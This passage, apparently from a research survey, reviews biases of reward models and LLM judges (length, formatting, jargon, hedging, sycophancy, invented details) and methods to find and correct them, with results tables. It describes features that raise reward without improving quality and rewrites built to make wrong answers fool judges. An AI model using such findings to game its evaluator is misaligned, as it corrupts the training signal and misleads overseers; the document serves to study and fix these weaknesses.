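All four reward models were trained on the same collection, in which annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. The reward models preferred the jargon version in 47.5% of rewritten pairs, which is much closer to the annotators' 54.4% than to the test raters' 20.9%, so they may have learned the training labels fairly accurately. Jargon often comes with expertise in ordinary answers, but the rewrites add only the jargon, so a model that learned to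 treat jargon as a sign of expertise will misjudge them. This is only a correlation between labels and behaviour. The experiment that added a few hundred formatted pairs to a training set is better evidence that skewed labels cause such preferences.

The queries used to test length, structure and jargon were single sentences from Chatbot Arena that didn't indicate who was asking. A cardiologist, for example, might have preferred the jargon. The study provided little context throughout and never varied the amount, so the results can't show whether the preferences would weaken if the evaluators knew more.

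There is evidence, though, that a reward model's weight on a surface feature can depend on the question. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) measured how much adding a list changed the score from Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter model that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The average change was 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts, indistinguishable from zero, but 2.30 on requests for how-to guides. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a change of 2.30 is enough to raise the probability that a response is preferred from 50% to 91%. The effect of bold text was 0.39 on the broad mixture and 1.04 on the how-to requests.

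Because these are score gaps rather than win rates, they rule out a constant weight on lists for this model. But they don't show that the weight grows when context is missing, because lists suit instructions, and a request for instructions makes the right format clearer to the evaluator than most prompts do.

### Retraining against a known feature

Once researchers know that a reward model overvalues a feature, they can train it on examples in which the answer with that feature is rejected. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer and the preference label unchanged. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, added some ordinary Arena examples for structure and jargon, and fine-tuned the reward models on the combined data.

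Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
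| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements on jargon and vagueness are clearly larger than chance. For structure and sycophancy, the models did not overvalue the feature before retraining, and after it they favored the feature less often than people do. This follows naturally from the method, because the feature appears only in the rejected answers of the new pairs, so the model can reduce its loss by penalizing the feature. Adding it to the chosen answers equally often would teach the model to ignore it.

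Another approach keeps the original pairs and learns less from the suspicious ones. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use simple rules to make variants of each chosen answer with less formatting, padding or stock phrasing. Let m be the current score gap between the chosen and rejected answers, and m′ the gap after the chosen answer has lost its surface cues. The pair's sensitivity s and its weight w in the training loss are

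s = average of |m − m′| + μ · (share of variants with m′ < 0)

w = max(0.1, 1 − s).

If removing the formatting cuts the gap from 1.0 to 0.6, then s is 0.4 and the pair gets 60% of its normal weight. If the chosen answer no longer wins without its formatting, the μ term lowers the weight further.

On the hard part of RM-Bench, where surface cues are a poor guide to quality, this raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Guessing would give 50%, so style no longer pulled the smaller model below chance, but it still did no better than guessing. The weights have to be updated during training. When Liu and colleagues computed them only once, before training, accuracy dropped to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training, because an untrained reward model hasn't yet developed the preferences that the method is meant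 to detect. One weakness is that s is measured in raw reward units. If all of a model's reward gaps grow, the changes in those gaps grow too, so its pairs lose weight even if its relative reliance on formatting stays the same.

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) penalizes the correlation between the score and several features at once, much as ODIN did for length. All these methods require someone to specify beforehand which features to look for.

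### Searching without a list

Wang and colleagues automated that step. They gave a language model several answers to one prompt along with their reward scores, but reversed the scores, and asked which features distinguished the answers that now appeared to score low. This steered the model towards features that look like faults but earn high rewards. A second model then added each proposed feature to existing answers. A feature counted as a bias if it raised the average reward while Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as the judge, picked the altered version less than half the time. The search kept the candidates that came closest to meeting both conditions, generated four variations of each, and repeated this for five rounds.

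On questions about politics, Skywork-Reward-V2 gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. The search first proposed "minor spelling or typographical errors" because one of the sampled answers contained a typo. Such errors lowered the reward by 0.40, and a variation with repeated words lowered it by 0.76. But extra spacing raised it by 0.91, and triple spaces by 0.41, although Claude chose the triple-spaced answers only 3% of the time. A search limited to features that raised the reward would have dropped typos before reaching spacing. The model also scored triple-spaced answers higher on most other conversational topics. Policies almost never write this way, so they may not learn to exploit the bias in training.

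The reward model's preference for invented details is more worrying. On questions about plausible events that never happened, the search found that quotations attributed to officials raised the reward. Wang and colleagues then tested invented details more broadly by having models add subtly false specifics to the answers. The reward rose by 2.52 on average, while Claude preferred the false version only 15.6% of the time. When the reward model can't determine whether the event took place, confident detail may be the best evidence of quality it has. A judge without the source passages made a similar mistake about the cost of adding a second floor.

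A search that tests hundreds of features will find some apparent biases by chance. To limit this, Wang and colleagues retested the final candidates on new prompts, used rewriting models from three companies and required stronger evidence the more candidates they tested. They also removed duplicates and kept only features that seemed undesirable. This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 of the 17 held up in a last test on unseen prompts.

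The 10 confirmed biases could still include false positives, because the experiment compares rewritten answers with untouched originals, the same design that went wrong in the typo experiment. The rewriters were instructed not to correct mistakes, and GPT-5-mini rated most pairs as differing in little besides the intended feature. But GPT-5-mini was one of the three rewriters, and both precautions could miss a habit that all three share. A short program could avoid this problem for the triple spaces by inserting them without changing any words. Claude, rather than people, also sets the standard for what counts as a bias. One of the confirmed "biases" is explaining technical terms in brackets, which many readers would welcome.

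*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses human preferences for this purpose. It keeps a candidate only if the reward model disagrees with a clear human choice and the proposed explanation passes counterfactual tests in both directions. This standard is stricter, but the search starts from only 50 pairs per reward model and could easily miss rare biases.

The larger search can miss biases too. Wang and colleagues tested for this by adding an artificial bonus for openings like "Sure", for headers or for lists, and checking whether the first step proposed the right feature. It often did, even when random noise was much larger than the bonus, but it worked best when many of the sampled answers had the feature and many didn't. Later variations can reach features that are missing from the samples, as happened with the triple spaces.

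### When a rewrite makes a wrong answer more convincing

A search for biases can use the reasons LLM judges give for their verdicts as clues. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou et al., 2026) starts with seven known biases and pairs of answers in which one is better. A teacher model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites the worse answer to appeal to one of the biases. If the judge prefers the rewritten answer, it has to explain its choice and then elaborate on that explanation. The teacher names any new biases it finds in the explanation and merges duplicates. Judges' explanations are unreliable evidence of what influenced them, but here they only need to suggest candidate biases.

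Each candidate bias is then tested on JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs of objectively right and wrong answers. The teacher rewrites every wrong answer to appeal to the bias, which is added to the list if the judge then makes more errors. After up to four rounds, the search had found between 14 and 48 biases in each of the seven small open judges, and the rewrites had raised their error rates by 6.9 points on average. The biases included a preference for novel information and a preference for answers that match the source text exactly.

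The test is too easy to pass because it has no significance threshold, and a harmless rewrite would raise the error rate about half the time by chance. The results are consistent with some of the biases being noise. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was already wrong on 48.6% of the original pairs, had the most biases, at 48, but the smallest average rise in errors, at 4.5 points. The averages are also inflated because they were calculated on the same pairs used to decide which biases to keep. Chance selection alone probably can't explain a rise of 6.9 points, so the rewrites did mislead the judges, but it's unclear which of the named biases are real.

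It's also unclear whether the named bias misled them. A 72-billion-parameter model may make a wrong answer more persuasive whatever it is told to emphasize, and the study has no neutral rewrite for comparison. Lai and colleagues did check whether the rewriting had accidentally corrected the wrong answers. The share that matched the right answer rose only from 6.6% to 8.5%, too little to explain the extra errors.

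Length is a more likely explanation. On RewardBench, the rewrites raised Llama's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4% and Mistral's from 34.7% to 54.7%. Cutting the rewritten answers back to about their original length removed most of the increase, lowering the error rates to 27.9% and 36.1%. Lai and colleagues emphasize that these rates were still above the original ones, while the rates for answers that had only been lengthened and then cut were not, which supports a small effect besides length. But cutting an answer may also remove its conclusion, which would make it less convincing for a reason other than length.

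The discovered biases were still useful for training. Lai and colleagues rewrote the rejected answers in UltraFeedback to exploit these biases, then used DPO to train two judges on the altered data. The Mistral judge's error rate on RewardBench fell from 14.3% to 13.3%, whereas training on the unaltered data raised it to 20.6%. They also built a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro, from rewrites that had fooled another model whichever answer came first. GPT-4o got 74.7% of it wrong. Because the researchers selected the pairs for being deceptive, this result shows that strong judges can be fooled but doesn't measure how often that happens in normal use.

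### Patterns that a model doesn't use

In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model writes each suspected pattern as a line of code that is either true or false of a text, such as whether an answer has more than a certain number of list items. The same line can then check thousands of examples consistently. The search keeps a pattern if it predicts the label in one part of the data, after a correction for the number of patterns tested, and again in another part. To test whether a trained model uses the pattern, one language model edits texts to remove it, the code confirms that it is gone, and a second language model checks that the meaning is the same. The researchers then measure how much the trained model's prediction changes.

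That last stage matters because training data can contain a strong pattern that one model uses and another ignores. Ravuru and Srivastava built the method for text classifiers, and on two collections of film reviews it found words strongly associated with positive or negative labels. Removing any of the 13 words that occurred often enough to test had no significant effect on the classifier. But on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, an older language model called BERT relied on nine of ten patterns, and its successor RoBERTa relied on six.

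For reward models, the study only searched for patterns in the RewardBench 2 preference data and did not test a model, so its findings describe the benchmark. Apologetic refusals strongly predict the preferred answer in the safety section, as they should if many of the requests deserve a refusal. In the section on staying focused, length and heavy formatting mark the rejected answers, so a reward model that rewards those features would do badly. The search tried 95 patterns in the section on precise instructions and found nothing. That section may have no surface cues, or it may have cues like vagueness and flattery, which are hard to express in a line of code.

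## Instructions, rubrics and training for LLM judges

The easiest remedy for a judge's known bias is to warn the judge about it in the prompt. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings on Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B. Each judge had to pick the right answer from a pair in which the wrong one had a tempting feature, such as extra length, an invented citation, or neat headings and equations. The judges received an ordinary prompt, a prompt that named the bias, or an ordinary prompt followed by a second pass in which they criticized their own verdict for that bias and decided again.

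The warning raised accuracy against invented citations by 12 points for two judges and 24 for Gemma. It did almost nothing against length and formatting, where accuracy changed by about a point at most and five of the six changes were for the worse. Claude had little room to improve on these features, but when the wrong answer was longer, Gemma chose the right one only 76% of the time without the warning and 75% with it.

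Self-critique did better, raising Gemma's accuracy on the length pairs to 92% and improving 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. But the wrong answer always had the feature that the bias favors, so naming that feature in the critique also gives the judge a clue about which answer to reject. Claude's results on the length pairs are consistent with this. Its accuracy rose from 94.0% to 98.6% with a critique about length, but only to 94.8% with one about "any systematic bias". It reached 97.8% when given definitions of all seven biases without being told which one applied.

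Even without a warning about formatting, these judges rarely chose the wrong answer because of it. Claude still chose the right answer 97.6% of the time, which fits the idea that a preference for formatting matters mainly when the answers are otherwise close.

### Rubrics, reasoning and reversed order

Sadman Kabir Soumik (2026) tested close pairs directly, in a paper that shares the title *Judging the Judges* with Shi and colleagues' study of position bias. Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge on five models from 2024 and 2025. The first was a minimal prompt. Another used a rubric with scores for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, a third asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a fourth judged each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts disagreed. A combined strategy used the rubric, the reasoning and both orders. Most of the others pooled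 the verdicts of several calls or several models.

To measure style bias, Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash write two answers with the same content to each of 50 questions, one in plain prose and the other in Markdown (a simple code for headings, lists and bold text). Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The style score is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 means no preference and 1 means Markdown always won. The length score is calculated the same way, using pairs of a short answer, averaging 64 words, and a padded version averaging 178. The last three columns give the percentage of 400 MT-Bench comparisons in which the judge's verdict matched people's.

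| Judge | Style score | Length score, minimal prompt | Length score, combined | Agreement, minimal prompt | Agreement, rubric | Agreement, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 63.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 0.14 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 65.0 | 67.2 | 69.5 |
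| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.28 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 65.7 |

Four of the five judges strongly preferred Markdown. Position bias was at most 0.04, but the test used two identical answers, which a judge can easily recognize as a tie. On the MT-Bench pairs, showing GPT-4o the answers in both orders raised its ties from 4% to 21%, so the order must have changed at least a sixth of its verdicts.

It's less clear how much of the preference for Markdown is excessive. Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time, while the four LLM judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. But two people are too few to set a reliable standard, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people liked structured answers about as much as reward models did.

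The two versions of each answer have the same content, so their quality should be nearly equal on every topic, as it is for the egg answer written as prose and as a list. All five judges had their lowest scores on creative writing, where scores should have been highest if judges relied more on formatting when the task was vague. Claude's score fell from 1.00 on mathematics to 0 on creative writing, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.35 to −0.45. Each score is based on only 20 verdicts, and judges may have had good reason to vary, since headings suit a derivation better than a story. The result is evidence against the idea that open-endedness alone makes judges rely more on formatting, but it can't show what happens when a particular question loses its context.

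The rubric alone changed agreement with people by between −1.0 and +2.2 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal, the rubric lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 58.5%. Step-by-step reasoning was more useful, raising Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%. It also lowered Claude's style score from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, but both scores were above 0.7 under the combined strategy.

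The combined strategy made four of the five judges favour longer answers more. The rubric's "completeness" and "depth of reasoning" criteria may have encouraged this, since padding can look like either. But the rubric can't be the only cause, because step-by-step reasoning alone raised GPT-4o's length score from −0.04 to 0.26. These scores are rough because there were only 50 pairs, and in 16 of them the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original.

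Part of the combined strategy's gain in agreement may come from the judge calling more ties. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while Gemini Flash called 4% ties with the minimal prompt and 16% with the combined one. Only exact matches counted, so more ties could raise agreement without any change in what the judge prefers. On LLMBar, which has no ties, the combined strategy lowered Llama's accuracy by 13 points.

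### Checking verdicts against the judge's own scores

A judge can fill in every line of a rubric and still reach its verdict some other way. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, looked for this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult Chatbot Arena prompts. Judges compared each model's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale. The researchers fitted the regression

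verdict = β₀ + β₁ · correctness + β₂ · completeness + … + β₅ · style + error,

along with a version that adds squares and products of the scores. They took whichever fitted better and reported the share of variation in the verdicts that it left unexplained.

The unexplained share was 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, it was 52% with reasoning on and about 60% with it off. For DeepSeek-R1-32B it was 71% with reasoning on and roughly 90% with it off, so this judge's verdicts were only weakly related to the scores it had just given.

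The unexplained part may have sources other than a surface prior. The prompt asked judges to consider how much each criterion should matter in the given domain. A judge that gives correctness more weight on a mathematics problem and style more weight on a poem is following that instruction, but a regression with one set of weights for all prompts leaves the difference unexplained. Some of the unexplained part is also noise, because the researchers recorded "no preference" whenever they couldn't extract an answer.

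The scores are also suspiciously similar across criteria, with rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs. Some correlation is expected because good models tend to be better at everything, but a wordy model should score higher on completeness and lower on conciseness. Correlations this high suggest that the judge forms one general impression and bases all five scores on it. If length or formatting shaped that impression, the rubric would hide the bias, because the judge would report a preference for formatting as a high score for correctness. Even a close fit between the scores and the judge's verdicts wouldn't rule this out.

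These problems don't show up in Arena-Hard's final ranking. After the verdicts were converted to Elo-style ratings, the regression explained 99.8% of the variation. Some of that smoothing is legitimate, since averaging over hundreds of prompts should remove random error. But averaging doesn't remove a constant preference for some feature, because that preference shifts verdicts in the same direction on every prompt.

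### Words that a rubric leaves open

Rubrics can help. Kumar and colleagues found that stating the requirements reduced false alarms, and Zarei and colleagues got more consistent verdicts across the two presentation orders when judges reflected on each criterion and could call a tie. But if a rubric doesn't specify how to trade off its criteria, the judge has to decide, as Pan and colleagues showed. The individual terms in a rubric may also be unclear.

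*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* distinguishes ambiguous words from vague ones. An ambiguous word has several distinct meanings. For example, "harmful" may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague word, like "tall", has one meaning with no sharp boundary. A definition can settle which meaning is intended, but borderline cases remain. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that depict "sex acts", because a state law had banned such books. The Bible has passages that might qualify, and a yes or no answer hides the judgment needed to decide whether they do.

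The contested terms mentioned earlier, "objectivity" and "legitimate viewpoints", come from a rubric that OpenAI used to measure political bias in ChatGPT's answers. Judges may interpret such terms differently. In an experiment the paper cites, a panel of models applied the written principles Anthropic has used to train its models and disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what counts as humanity's benefit.

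More detailed rules might make judges agree, but the paper argues that this agreement could hide a debatable choice, and that it is better to use methods that expose borderline cases. In one such method, a judge applies several paraphrases of the same policy, and any case where its verdicts differ goes to the people who wrote the policy. This could catch a judge that is sensitive to the policy's wording, but it would miss one that picks the better-formatted answer under every paraphrase.

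### When several ratings are defensible

Developers usually check a judge by comparing its ratings with the majority rating from human raters. This makes sense only if each item has one correct rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check judges on items without a single correct rating.

They distinguish a forced choice, in which a rater picks one option, from a response set, which contains every option the rater finds reasonable. A yes-or-no question has two options but three possible response sets: yes, no, and both. They call a task underspecified when it has more possible response sets than options, so a forced choice loses information. Adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers seem reasonable would fix the yes-or-no question.

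For a given item, let θ be the distribution of response sets that careful raters would give. Let E be a matrix of the chances that a slip of attention turns one set into another, and F a matrix of the chances that a rater with a given set picks each option when forced. The distribution of forced choices is then

O = F(Eθ).

Suppose that 20% of raters find a comment clearly toxic, 20% find it clearly harmless, and 60% could accept either label. If raters in the last group choose "toxic" nine times in ten when forced to pick one label, 74% of all ratings will be "toxic". If they choose it one time in ten, the figure is 26%, even though the raters' views are the same. A judge that finds the same labels acceptable, but usually picks the other one when both are acceptable, would therefore appear to disagree badly with people.

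When a judge has to choose between two acceptable answers, a preference for length would be part of its own version of F.

Guerdan and colleagues therefore recommend collecting and comparing response sets from people and judges. In a test with five commercial models that rated the toxicity of online comments, the judge that the usual method ranked best performed 34% worse than the one their method selected. The gap could differ for chat answers. Their model also assumes that all raters with the same response set resolve their doubts the same way. This is questionable when the answers differ in length, because people prefer different lengths.

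### Training judges on tempting wrong answers

Training can change a judge's preferences instead of just giving it instructions. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, first built a benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, to measure what needs changing. It covers twelve biases in four groups:

- superficial quality: length, citations, attractive formatting, assertive wording, flattery, emotional tone and concrete detail;
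- context: a claim that most people prefer one answer, or a phrase between the answers that makes the second look like a reconsidered version of the first;
- presentation: the order of the answers;
- identity: a statement of the writer's gender or race.

They leave out cases in which a judge simply misses a mistake, since that is a lack of ability rather than a bias.

The benchmark starts from pairs with human preference labels. In the tests of superficial features, a Gemini model adds the feature to the worse answer and weakens or removes it in the better one. A stronger Gemini model then rejudges the pairs, and the benchmark keeps only those where it agrees on which answer is better. Zhou and colleagues count the verdicts that were right on the original pair and become wrong on the altered one. The table gives these as a percentage of the initially right verdicts, followed by the number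 of changes in each direction. Reward models score answers one at a time, so they are not given the tests of order and context.

| Evaluator | Length | Formatting | All biases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 35.2 | 1,087 | 118 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 10.2 | 384 | 291 |
| Prometheus 7B, fine-tuned as a judge | 51.2 | 53.2 | 42.4 | 1,251 | 352 |
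| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reward model | 38.2 | 35.2 | 23.3 | 588 | 161 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B | 15.5 | 20.4 | 11.4 | 288 | 243 |

The two reward models were equally accurate on the original pairs, at 83%, but one was twice as easy to mislead, so ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of this weakness. Even the strongest evaluators had trouble with formatting.

The percentages make good evaluators look worse than they are, because any inconsistent judge will turn some right verdicts into wrong ones. Skywork's verdicts changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right almost equally often, so the added features reduced its overall accuracy only slightly, while GPT-3.5 Turbo lost far more right verdicts than it gained. The filter complicates this comparison because it keeps pairs that a strong model got right after the rewriting, and these may be easier than the originals.

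Zhou and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models resist bias better than models fine-tuned for judging. But the fine-tuned judges they tested are small, and some are old. Selene, built on Llama 3.1 8B, erred less often than plain Llama 3.1 8B (23.9% against 31.6%).

For training, they had GPT-4o write additional rejected answers that contain errors but display one of the features prominently. LLM judges first imitate examples of GPT-4o's reasoning about such pairs and then go through reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts. Reward models minimize

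−log [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s⁻/τ) + Σ exp(s̃ᵢ/τ))],

where s⁺ is the score of the chosen answer, s⁻ that of the original rejected answer, and the s̃ᵢ are the scores of the tempting wrong ones. The constant τ sets how sharply the loss responds to score gaps. With a single rejected answer and τ = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry loss.

After this training, a judge built on Qwen2.5-7B switched to the wrong verdict in 10.8% of the cases it had initially judged correctly, compared with 20.7% after the same training without the tempting answers and 26.9% before any training. The rate for a Llama reward model was 9.3%, compared with 31.2% after conventional training.

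However, these judges seem to have learned to treat a confident tone or neat formatting as a sign of a bad answer. If they had learned to ignore these features, they would be about equally accurate on the original and altered pairs, but the Qwen judge's accuracy rose from 72.1% on the original pairs to 77.4% on the altered ones, and the Llama reward model's from 77.2% to 83.7%. Without the tempting answers in training, both did much worse on the altered pairs. Treating the features as a bad sign helps on the benchmark because the worse answer nearly always has the feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues' retraining had the same weakness.

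Both models also lost about four points of accuracy on another benchmark, JudgeBench, but their accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Using more of the tempting answers mostly made the LLM judge worse at general evaluation without making it more robust.

### Typed decision models

A typed decision model takes a text and a question with fixed options, and returns a probability for each option in a single pass, without generating text. Most are language models with their text output replaced. Perplexity Decider, for example, is Qwen3.8-27B with a small layer that scores the options. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* compared eight decision models with seven LLM judges in October 2026. A typical decision model cost 37 times less per verdict than a 2026 LLM judge and took a sixth of the time.

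The comparison used twelve bias tests and, to separate bias from inconsistency, subtracted the share of verdicts that changed when the judge received the same prompt twice. JudgeBiasBench lacks this correction. All eight decision models were biased in at least three tests, and all eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places, even though the prompt told them to ignore order. Under the same instruction, order hardly affected five 2026 LLM judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but the comparison didn't test a prompt without the instruction, so it may not be the reason. Averaging a decision model's probabilities over both orders removes order bias by construction.

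Turning an LLM into a decision model can make it more biased. When the prompt included a false claim that most people preferred the worse answer, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance, while two decision models built on it changed 26 and 27 more. The cause could be the extra training, the lack of a written explanation, or something else.

Several tests added the same feature to the better answer as well as to the worse one. Adding an invented citation to the worse answer raised a typical decision model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, which would look like robustness if the test had stopped there. Adding one to the better answer lowered accuracy to 41%, because the models were avoiding citations. Similarly, all five 2026 LLM judges became less likely to choose the better answer when it was padded, although the prompt told them to ignore length, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo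 had rewarded padding. The newer judges may have been right to penalize it, because both answers in these pairs were correct and the better one was only clearer, and padding can make an answer less clear. The same doubt applies to the largest effect in the study, a fall in accuracy from 99% to 42% when the better answer was given an emotional tone.

In most tests, the features changed verdicts that were already uncertain. Decision models flipped 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Giving each feature a constant weight would produce this pattern, as would giving a constant weight to position when the answers are swapped. But citations on the better answer and emotional tone flipped confident verdicts too.

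Decision models would also make the prose-and-list test from the egg example easier to run. LLM judges usually give only a verdict, so measuring a small preference takes many comparisons. A decision model gives a probability, which converts directly into log-odds. The October study measured average changes in probability but did not vary the context.

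## Removing biases from a finished reward model

Retraining a reward model on altered pairs takes new data and can change much more than the targeted bias. Some researchers instead keep the trained model and correct how it computes its score. *One Bias After Another*, the study that found newer reward models overcorrecting for length, does this by deleting a direction from the model's internal state. The study covers five open reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and one from 2023 built on DeBERTa, an older and smaller kind of language model.

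### Finding and deleting a direction

Let h be the reward model's internal state at the last token, written as a long list of numbers. The final layer is usually linear, so the score is

r = w · h + b,

where w gives each number in h a fixed weight. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

To find the direction for verbosity, the researchers collected correct solutions to school mathematics problems in two versions, one of ordinary length and one much longer. They averaged h over the long versions, subtracted the average over the ordinary ones, and scaled the result to length 1. The result, p, is the probe, and p · h measures how verbose an answer looks to the model. Before the model computes its score, the correction removes that component:

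h′ = h − (p · h) p.

With a linear final layer, the deletion changes the score by −(p · h)(w · p). Suppose w · p is −0.4, so the model penalizes verbosity, and p · h is 3 for a long answer and 1 for a short one. The deletion adds 1.2 to the long answer's score and 0.4 to the short one's, which cancels the long answer's relative penalty of 0.8. If w · p were positive, the deletion would cancel a bonus for verbosity instead. Most probes needed about 500 examples per dataset, and the deletion adds almost no compute to scoring.

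In the egg example, deleting the direction for lists would set the surface difference to zero for every question, including those where a list is the better format. It would also remove any extra weight that lists gain when context is missing, if that weight lies along the same direction. The study didn't vary the context, so it can't show whether this is the case.

### Biases that yielded and biases that persisted

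For the length test, each model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words, while the correct ones averaged 171 in their ordinary version and 477 in their long version. The table shows how often each model chose the correct solution, in percent.

| Reward model | Ordinary length, before | Ordinary length, after deletion | Long version, before | Long version, after deletion |
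|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa scored 83.7% only by choosing the longer solution, and without that cue it did no better than guessing. The four newer models favored shorter solutions and lost 8 to 25 points when the correct solution was long. Deletion recovered most of that loss for three of them, but the improvement for the fourth, Skywork's Llama model, wasn't statistically significant. Part of the original penalty on long solutions may have been deserved, as with the LLM judges that penalized padding.

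The correction also reduced the models' penalty for hedging to about zero. Without it, starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered their accuracy by 22.6 points on average. The corrected models still favoured the direct wording on questions they got right, and usually favoured the hedged wording on questions they got wrong. A bias against hedging matters when a prompt gives little context, because a cautious answer may then be the best one available.

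Deletion can remove useful information too. One test measured whether the models preferred stated confidence ("low", "medium" or "high") that matched correctness. Full deletion raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's 8B Qwen model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for its Llama model. Half-strength deletion left the Llama model's correlation intact. Results for position bias were also mixed, with large improvements for DeBERTa and little change for some newer models.

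The correction did not reliably remove sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the models could otherwise get right, they favored the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time. Deleting the direction for agreement often reduced this, but it also reduced agreement with users who were right. For Skywork's 8B Qwen model on one dataset, agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. On questions the model got wrong without a suggestion, agreement with correct suggestions fell from 57.0% to 16.8%.

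The study also classes a preference for the writing style of particular language models as too complex for this correction. To measure it, the researchers calculated how much more probable an answer was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text that was relatively probable under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. A preference for the reward model's own base model doesn't fully explain this, since the smallest Skywork model's scores had a correlation of −0.05 with its base model's style. The pattern also isn't necessarily a bias, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may give higher probability to better answers.

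### Length correlations and accuracy after deletion

The researchers then applied the length probe to RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark that they had not used to build the probe. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa but rose from 0.27–0.47 to 0.31–0.50 for the other four models. One would expect a rise in those four, because they had penalized padding and the probe removed that penalty. Their scores had correlated positively with length despite the penalty, so, as with ODIN, a correlation pooled over many prompts is a poor guide to length bias.

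Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, both after the length deletion alone and after several deletions combined. Under the paper's statistical test, any loss of less than 5 points was acceptable. That threshold is lenient, but no model lost more than about 2 points from a single deletion.

A better test of length bias compares answers to the same prompt. When each model chose the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, deletion reduced the average size of the correlation with length within a prompt from 0.076 to 0.007. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

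### Subtracting the length trend

Post-hoc length calibration, a method by Huang and colleagues, adjusts a reward model's scores using only the scores and the lengths of the answers. It uses a locally weighted regression to estimate the typical score at each length and subtracts that estimate from each answer's score. For example, if 100-word answers typically score 1.0 and 300-word answers 2.5, a 100-word answer that scored 1.4 is adjusted to 0.4 and a 300-word answer that scored 2.7 to 0.2, so the shorter answer now ranks higher. The method needs no preference labels or access to the model's internal state, and it takes very little compute.

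However, the trend combines all prompts. According to *One Bias After Another*, calibration reduced the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval prompts. Within individual prompts, the average size of the correlation was 0.116, slightly higher than the 0.10 without correction.

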